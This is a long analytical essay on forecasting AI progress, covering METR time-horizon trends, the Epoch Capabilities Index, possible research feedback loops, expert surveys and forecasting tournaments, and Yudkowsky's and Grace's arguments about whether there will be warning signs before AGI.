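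In January 2026 METR (2026) released new estimates based on more tasks, in which the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later. Extending the 89-day trend would have predicted a horizon of 320 × 2^(73/89) minutes for Opus 4.6, or about 9.4 hours. The seven-month trend gives about 6.8 hours.

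METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, above both predictions. The comparison is inexact because in March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. The 12 hours includes this correction, but the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 doesn't. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by a full fifth, the predictions would fall to 7.5 and 5.4 hours, and Opus 4.6 would be further above them.

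METR's measurement of Opus 4.6, which David Rein of METR called "extremely noisy," does not show that progress had accelerated again. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean the model was no better than Opus 4.5, and the high end would mean the horizon had doubled every 20 days. Both predictions lie well inside this range.

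The same noise matters much less over a longer period. The table uses Lee's rounded figures, and the last column divides the time since the previous model by the number of doublings.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

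From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about every 141 days. The doubling time would be 170 days if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, and 106 days if it was 66 hours. So an interval too wide for judging one release still gives a fairly good estimate of the three-year average.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by varying METR's analysis. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some tasks had few successful attempts and some had none. When the check allowed for this, the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if better contractors had attempted the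 harder tasks, but the check could not test for this.

The slope matters more than the starting level for predicting when an event will happen. Suppose the event is the horizon reaching 160 hours, or about a month of work. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon gets there in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days and in April 2028 if it doubles every seven months. At the faster rate, a starting level that is off by a factor of 2.3 moves the date by only about three and a half months.

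This assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which Fithian (2026) disputes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If he is right, the table understates the recent acceleration, because the early gains were slow even though they came in the easier range.

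### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique in Transformer, lists differences that METR itself acknowledged. In METR's tasks, a program scores the answers, no one else is involved, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR measured how long the tasks take humans using a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers.

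Data from inside AI companies now give a rough check on trend extrapolation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If METR's curve also describes this work, and the midpoint of each range is representative, the 50 per cent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 10 minutes in October. That is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, but the doubling time, about five months, is similar to METR's. So the benchmark seems to be a poor guide to how long a task an agent can handle at work, but a better guide to how fast that length is growing.

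Trend extrapolation does worse at higher reliability. By the same rough curve, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Most of the improvement came on long tasks that agents still usually fail. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also estimated 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

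Two data points, both from tasks of two hours or more, are weak evidence about tasks that take a quarter of an hour. The mix of work may also have changed, because researchers tend to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent at writing the software that runs finished models for users. Still, the headline trend has so far been a bad forecast for employers who need 80 per cent reliability.

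### An index of many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single number, so it does not depend on one set of tasks. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability A and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts a score of 1/(1 + e^(−a(A − D))), where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the published scores. The index can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests.

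The formula also explains how an index can rise steadily while scores on individual benchmarks jump. One example is a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a = 0.2.

| Ability of the model | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 130 | 2% |
| 140 | 12% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 160 | 88% |
| 170 | 98% |

If ability rises by 16 points a year, the benchmark score stays near zero for a long time, then goes from 12 to 88 per cent in 15 months. Anyone who followed only this benchmark would see a sudden breakthrough.

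The index has been rising at about that rate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. During the same months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent on the standard harness.

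Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. At 16 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.75 months, close to the four months that recent readings of METR's chart suggest. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the rule comes from METR's own models, so it isn't an independent check.

However, no one knows what score on the index would amount to machine intelligence. If the present trend continues, the index will reach 200 in the autumn of 2028 and 250 near the end of 2031. But Epoch built the index to compare models, and its calculation doesn't tie any score to a particular ability. A forecaster can estimate when the index will reach a score, but needs another argument to connect that score to an event. The time horizon is easier to interpret, but METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate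 all jobs, because most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks.

### When the tests run out

METR's measurements have become less precise for the most capable models, because to place a model on its curve METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

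METR has tried to extend it. The full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

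Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and is hard to apply to choices such as which research direction to take. If machine intelligence requires that kind of judgement, the best-measured trends leave out some of the most important abilities.

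### Trends that feed on themselves

Extrapolation also assumes that whatever has driven progress will continue at the same strength. AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so progress in AI may be one cause of further progress.

Suppose that the index rises by 14 points a year at first, and that each 20 points it gains double the speed of research.

| Time elapsed | Points gained at a steady rate | Points gained with feedback |
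|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 8 |
| 1 year | 14 | 19 |
| 18 months | 21 | 38 |
| 2 years | 28 | 102 |

Shortly after two years the formula gives an infinite index, as in Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings. In reality, a shortage of chips or some other limit would slow the process before then. The table's first row is worrying because after six months a forecaster would have to distinguish a gain of eight points from a gain of seven, and the noise in the data is much larger than that one-point difference.

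Slowdowns are just as hard to foresee. METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It did not try to fit a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and tiny differences in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

The best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought that most of it was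 due to AI. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

METR hedged this heavily. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis of the comparison, may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to polls in which staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Naam adds that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

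OpenAI reports less acceleration. Its internal index has risen only 17 per cent faster than Epoch's longer-term estimate, and its researchers told the company that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. At Anthropic, feedback from better assistants into AI development looks fairly well established, but its size is uncertain, and a doubling there does not mean that the whole field is moving twice as fast.

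The people best placed to foresee the acceleration did not expect it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration is also much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue for a single step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate. Outsiders who extend the public trend therefore have older data than the builders, and this lag matters more the faster the trend is rising.

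## How well forecasters have done

Greenblatt had given a number for the speed-up he expected, so readers can see how surprised he was. Others have recorded their expectations of AI in surveys, tournaments and published scenarios, and many of the dates they named have passed. Their errors are often large, with some forecasts overestimating progress and others underestimating it.

### Asking the researchers

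AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will overtake people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than the usual sense of machine intelligence because it includes physical work.

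The headline date in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) combines many researchers' answers. Some researchers gave the years by which they thought the event had certain probabilities of happening, and others gave the probability that it would happen by certain years. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

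Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging forecasts both require judgement. Suppose one researcher gives machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 100 per cent chance by 2040, while another gives it a 10 per cent chance by 2040 and a 50 per cent chance by 2100. The average probability for 2040 is 55 per cent, so the combined forecast reaches 50 per cent before 2040, whereas averaging the two researchers' 50 per cent dates gives 2065.

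| Survey | Researchers | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The answers in the last round were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that the team invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and that about 10 per cent replied. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

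Nobody can score the headline date yet, but changes in it can show when forecasters were surprised. Forecasters who have taken all their evidence into account have no reason to expect their forecast to move one way rather than the other, so a big move means that something surprised them. The date became about twelve years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Part of that change could come from the wider sample, since the third survey covered six venues and the second covered two.

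Before that, opinion had barely moved, and some of it had shifted towards later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016, whose combined date slipped from 2062 to 2076. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey they carried out in 2012 and 2013, which gave even odds by 2040 to 2050, though for an easier target than doing every task. The most recent date is close to what that smaller group of experts said more than a decade ago.

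### Two questions, 77 years apart

The surveys also include a question about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. But in the first survey, researchers expected machines to do all tasks by 2061 and all occupations by 2138, 77 years later.

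AI Impacts says that the questions about tasks and occupations have always had very different answers. In the latest round the gap was still 56 years, and the researchers who ran the survey said the reason was unclear. A plausible reason is that people think of a "task" as something that can be specified and tested, and of an "occupation" as everything a particular surgeon or teacher does in a week.

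The change in wording shifts the forecast date six times as far as the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did. Surveys can therefore track changes in opinion if the question stays the same, but the date itself is not very reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this framing effect among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that respondents may be unusually optimistic about their field.

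### A tournament with answers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament that rewarded accuracy, as surveys of this kind rarely do. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022. Of these, 80 were experts in fields related to catastrophic risk and 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Only 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025, on subjects from nuclear weapons and carbon capture to AI benchmarks (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

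One question was whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Participants also forecast the best scores on three benchmarks for June 2025, and the table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
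|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. General forecasting skill didn't make up for knowing less about AI, at least on these four questions. Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well.

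The Brier score is the usual way to grade a forecast like the one on the Olympiad. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' average probability was 0.023, which gives a score of (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. The experts' average gives 0.84. Someone who had answered 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

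A single bad score proves little, as with Fermi's ten per cent, because a forecaster who rightly gives an event a 10 per cent chance still scores 0.81 when it happens. A good forecaster reliably beats a slightly worse one only over many questions. If every event has a true probability of 70 per cent, a forecaster who always says 70 has an expected score of 0.21, and one who always says 60 has an expected score of 0.22. Over 38 questions, the worse forecaster will come out ahead more than one time in five. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 questions.

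Multiplying the forecast probabilities for the four AI outcomes overstates how wrong the forecasters were, because the outcomes weren't independent. Language models improved much faster after 2022 than most people expected, which raised the scores on all four at once, so the tournament recorded something closer to one large surprise than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

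### Later panels

In 2025 the institute began surveying experts every month instead of once. Its panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The project also surveys the general public.

Its members have also been too cautious about measured progress. They forecast a best score of 14 per cent on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems, but models reached 33 per cent. They also expected the 80 per cent time horizon to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours in May. If the horizon doubles every four months, as recent measurements suggest, it would reach 3.4 hours about two weeks after that measurement.

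Portfolio reports that the public predicted slower progress than the experts in 71 per cent of forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. The company heads have an interest in optimism, but the experts would have been more accurate on the panel's two benchmark questions if they had moved towards their view.

One question described several scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later say that each had come closest to reality. Readers first took the average answer for the "rapid" scenario, 23 per cent, as its probability. But an expert who thought rapid progress impossible would still answer 25 per cent if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

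### Prize problems in mathematics

The widest disagreement the panel recorded was over whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had given AI even odds of doing so within about 27 years, or by around 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

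Others were far too early. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades named people's forecasts for that year, records Aidan McLau's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve such a problem in 2025, but none did. It also marks as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then.

In late November 2026 Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems. Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter report is weak evidence for such a major claim. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. Because Alpöge co-wrote the proof, it may not count as a problem that AI solved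 alone. If it holds up, it came some 24 years before the date at which researchers in 2023 gave even odds, and less than a year after McLau's forecast expired.

### A scenario that ran ahead

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the most detailed of the forecasts that predicted faster progress than has occurred. It describes month by month how a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have said that this timeline was faster than their median forecast, though close to what most of them considered the single most likely course.

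In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
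| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

To turn the 65 per cent into new dates, they divided the scenario's timings by 0.65. In the scenario, takeoff runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. The adjusted range is 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which pushed the takeoff back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

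The single figure is an average across categories. When the authors averaged the 15 individual predictions instead, the mean pace was 75 per cent and the median 84, but seven of the 15 concerned compute. Time horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. The authors also graded their own predictions, though they had made the grading easier to check by publishing numbers.

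AI 2027 predicted, without giving a probability, that training a model to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker by late 2025. When the forecasters graded this prediction, they thought models were very good at helping people hack but were unsure what models could do alone. A few months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its hacking ability was a by-product, but some outsiders had described it a year ahead and missed the date by only a few months.

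Respondents to a separate survey of forecasts for 2025 overestimated benchmark scores, as the scenario did. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 per cent by the end of the year, and it was 81. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. It adds that this link is less obvious than it seems, since someone can expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still think they are a poor measure of real ability.

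In 2025, informed people overestimated AI's test scores and underestimated its sales. Judging the speed of AI by only one of these measures would have given the wrong idea about the other.

### A date that moved away

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked since 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* shows the median forecast in early 2025, and later copies of the page show how it changed.

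| Reading | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | |
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | |

The Metaculus median put "weak AGI" 20 months away in August 2025 and 25 months away in July 2026. Over almost four years, the median date returned to roughly where it had started, after being much earlier in between. When someone opened the betting question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median was 18 October 2025, but weak AGI had not arrived by that date.

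AI progress did not stall between 2025 and 2026, when nearly every measure of it rose quickly. The question requires a single system to pass every test, and one of the tests is the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which one bettor gave as a reason to bet against it. Companies earn nothing by meeting the conditions, so a firm whose model could do it may never try. A related Metaculus question about stronger AI, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, accepts either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Users are therefore forecasting partly what a company will choose to demonstrate and partly how a small panel will vote.

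### Extrapolation against judgement

If experts so often misjudge the pace, extrapolating the trend might do better. Few cases allow a comparison, and extrapolation did not do better in every one.

The panel's forecast for time horizons is the clearest evidence for this. The panel predicted a horizon of only 3.4 hours at the end of December. On the older trend, in which horizons double every seven months, that would require a horizon of about 1.6 hours in May, half what METR measured. The experts either started from an out-of-date figure or expected progress to slow sharply. Starting from the measured value, a seven-month doubling time gives more than 6 hours by the end of the year, and a four-month doubling time gives more than 10.

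*AI 2027* offers a second comparison, because it extended trends for some quantities and used judgement for others. Its compute forecasts and modelled time horizons were mostly on pace. It was badly wrong about how much AI would speed up AI research, for which there was hardly any data to extend. It overestimated the speed-up at the start, and a controlled trial by METR later found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks with the AI tools of early 2025.

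Extrapolation needs a series of past results, however, and many of the most important events have none. In 2022 no AI system had won any medal at the Olympiad, so there was no trend to extrapolate to gold. The prize problems also have no trend, because a system either has a proof or doesn't.

Someone who knows a trend well can also go wrong when applying it to other kinds of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reported making this mistake. He had expected models to manage software tasks about four times as long as METR's horizon when the results were cheap and easy to check, but found that the factor was about 20, and possibly over 100. On ordinary tasks at AI companies, horizons were two or three times shorter than METR's. He could not have learned any of this from the doubling time. Trends have predicted better than experts on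 measures with several years of history, when forecasting about a year ahead, but forecasts of machine intelligence need more than that.

### The forecasts since October 2026

The same forecasters have changed direction twice in under two years. After *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved later, to late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028, and the next update made it slightly earlier again. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group published another update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

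Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but not the size of these changes. He put the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worried that others were now treating it as the expected case. He also objected that forecasters had been slow to accept much of what lay behind the November revision, waiting for METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. That is a fair criticism, though outsiders had reason to discount claims from companies that profit from them, and their caution delayed the revision by a few months.

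AI researchers still disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that between 1 and 9 October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those polled, 22.3 per cent said that it already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 52.4 per cent said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the definition is far easier to meet than the one AI Impacts uses.

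## Whether warning signs would be recognised

In October 2026 AI researchers disagreed about whether AGI already existed, so they are unlikely to agree beforehand on which signs show that it is near. Even a correct forecast prepares only the people who believe it, so governments, the public and most of the field could still be unprepared.

The best-known argument on this point is Yudkowsky's 2017 essay claiming that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He meant that no event short of a working AGI will make everyone accept that it is time to act and know that everyone else accepts it too.

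### A room filling with smoke

Yudkowsky drew on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire, and smoke soon began to enter the room through a vent.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% of the time |
| One student and two actors who pretended not to care | 10% of the time |
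| Three students | 3 groups out of 8 |

If each member of a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in 98 per cent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). But nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened by something harmless. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. Since the others are doing the same, everyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

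Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm breaks this deadlock by making it common knowledge that the alarm has sounded, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people can walk out when they hear one without looking foolish.

He suggested a test of whether readers are in the same position over AI. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of AGI within some number of years, but feels too unsure to act on it, can imagine that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees on what to do. If they would then act without hesitation, their doubt was about other people, not the date.

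### Why every sign stays open to argument

Yudkowsky expects no such alarm partly because most experts can't see how close a technology is. It arrives when the best-informed team makes it work, but most experts estimate how far off it is from their own knowledge, which is only average for the field. Wilbur Wright and Fermi each misjudged a technology that they later built, and most of the world learned about the atomic bomb from Hiroshima. An expert who can't see how to build AGI will call it decades away, and will feel just as sure of this if another team is about to build it.

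Experts also judge how close AGI is by how hard their own work is. In 2017 people told Yudkowsky that one graduate student could do in a week roughly what the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But leading researchers move on to harder problems, so their work does not get easier, and they never feel the change they would take as a sign that AGI is close.

At a conference, he also asked a panel of well-known researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one suggested a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. Another said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader needs common sense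 to work out what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs scored 50 to 60 per cent, and within months one reached about 70.

Yudkowsky concluded that people with so little to say about the next two years have no basis for confidence about the next ten. That doesn't quite follow, because the panel could have been right that AGI was out of reach without knowing which easier tasks were also out of reach. But their silence does suggest that they hadn't based their confidence on a detailed picture of progress.

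His best argument concerns achievements that look like warning signs. People once thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, they learned mainly that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an observer gives a 10 per cent chance that AI is well on the way to general intelligence and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that chess has a shortcut that doesn't need it. A computer wins if either is true, so the chance of a win is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent. After a win, the chance that AI is well on the way rises only from 10 to 18 per cent, while the chance of a shortcut rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

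The argument is much weaker when one program does many unrelated things. If each of ten tasks has a 50 per cent chance of having its own shortcut, the chance that all ten have one is about one in a thousand. If the same program succeeds at all ten, the observer should then be 99 per cent sure that AI is well on the way. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He took AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional at Go in 2016, more seriously than Deep Blue because its methods were more general. A sceptic can still reply that the shortcuts are not independent. A language model may do well on all ten tasks because its training text contained something like each of them.

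A reader of the essay added a case in which even a perfect forecaster gets no warning. If you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a one, you should always expect to need another twenty rolls, even just before the one comes up. If AGI needs a single missing idea, and researchers have a 5 per cent chance of finding it each year, the correct forecast stays at twenty years until somebody finds it. Forecasts shorten only when the remaining work consists of many countable steps, as with the growth of compute.

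Yudkowsky expected people to keep arguing about whether AGI was near until shortly before it arrived. Researchers might solve frightening problems faster and faster, and a few cautious people might then suggest that AGI was perhaps fifteen years away. Others would object that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation, and heads of leading laboratories would still write articles calling it foolish to worry. He also thought there was a significant chance that outsiders would see little until a secret project succeeded.

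He concluded that work should start at once. Borrowing an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, he said that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody sensible would put off thinking about it until it was closer.

### Concern without an alarm

Grace (2021) agreed with about half of this but thought that Yudkowsky had misdescribed fire alarms, which people often ignore. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left quickly when a person in a safety vest did. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace was unsure how much this explained the deaths.

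She thought that when alarms do help, they help partly by waking people and making an unbearable noise. Often a school or employer will also be annoyed with anyone who stays. Alarms also give cautious people a reason to leave that they can cite besides their own nerves. Few of these effects depend on common knowledge, and most can work a little at a time.

She also questioned what the experiment proves, since there was no fire and the groups that stayed put were right. Three people who each doubt that the smoke means fire may have better grounds for staying than one person who does. But she accepted that people underreact somewhat when others are watching.

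In her account, concern normally builds through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, and another says it might be smoke. If someone then goes to look and comes back worried, the next person finds it less embarrassing to worry. In larger societies, some people become publicly concerned early, others join them, and eventually they may win over nearly everyone.

Her examples are mostly of this kind. In the 1970s a few biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference on safety, though other scientists opposed them until the end. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that chemicals called CFCs destroy ozone, and several countries banned some uses of them before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Even the bombing of Hiroshima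 was an unclear warning, because Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

A commenter replied that Grace had shown only that natural alarms are rare, which Yudkowsky would accept. The important question was whether people coordinate well in advance without one. The commenter thought there was little evidence that they do, and listed Covid-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, and climate change as failures. This is the better objection. The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was a real success, but it was cheap compared with slowing down AI, and in most of the commenter's cases people heard the warnings and carried on. Grace had conceded that the usual process does not look obviously adequate to the problem.

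She and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about whether there will be an alarm than about what happens without one. He expected opinion to stay roughly as it was until the end, and she expected it to move steadily. She also points out, as he does not, that people build fire alarms and decide in advance, while nobody is frightened, how much smoke should set them off.

### Canaries

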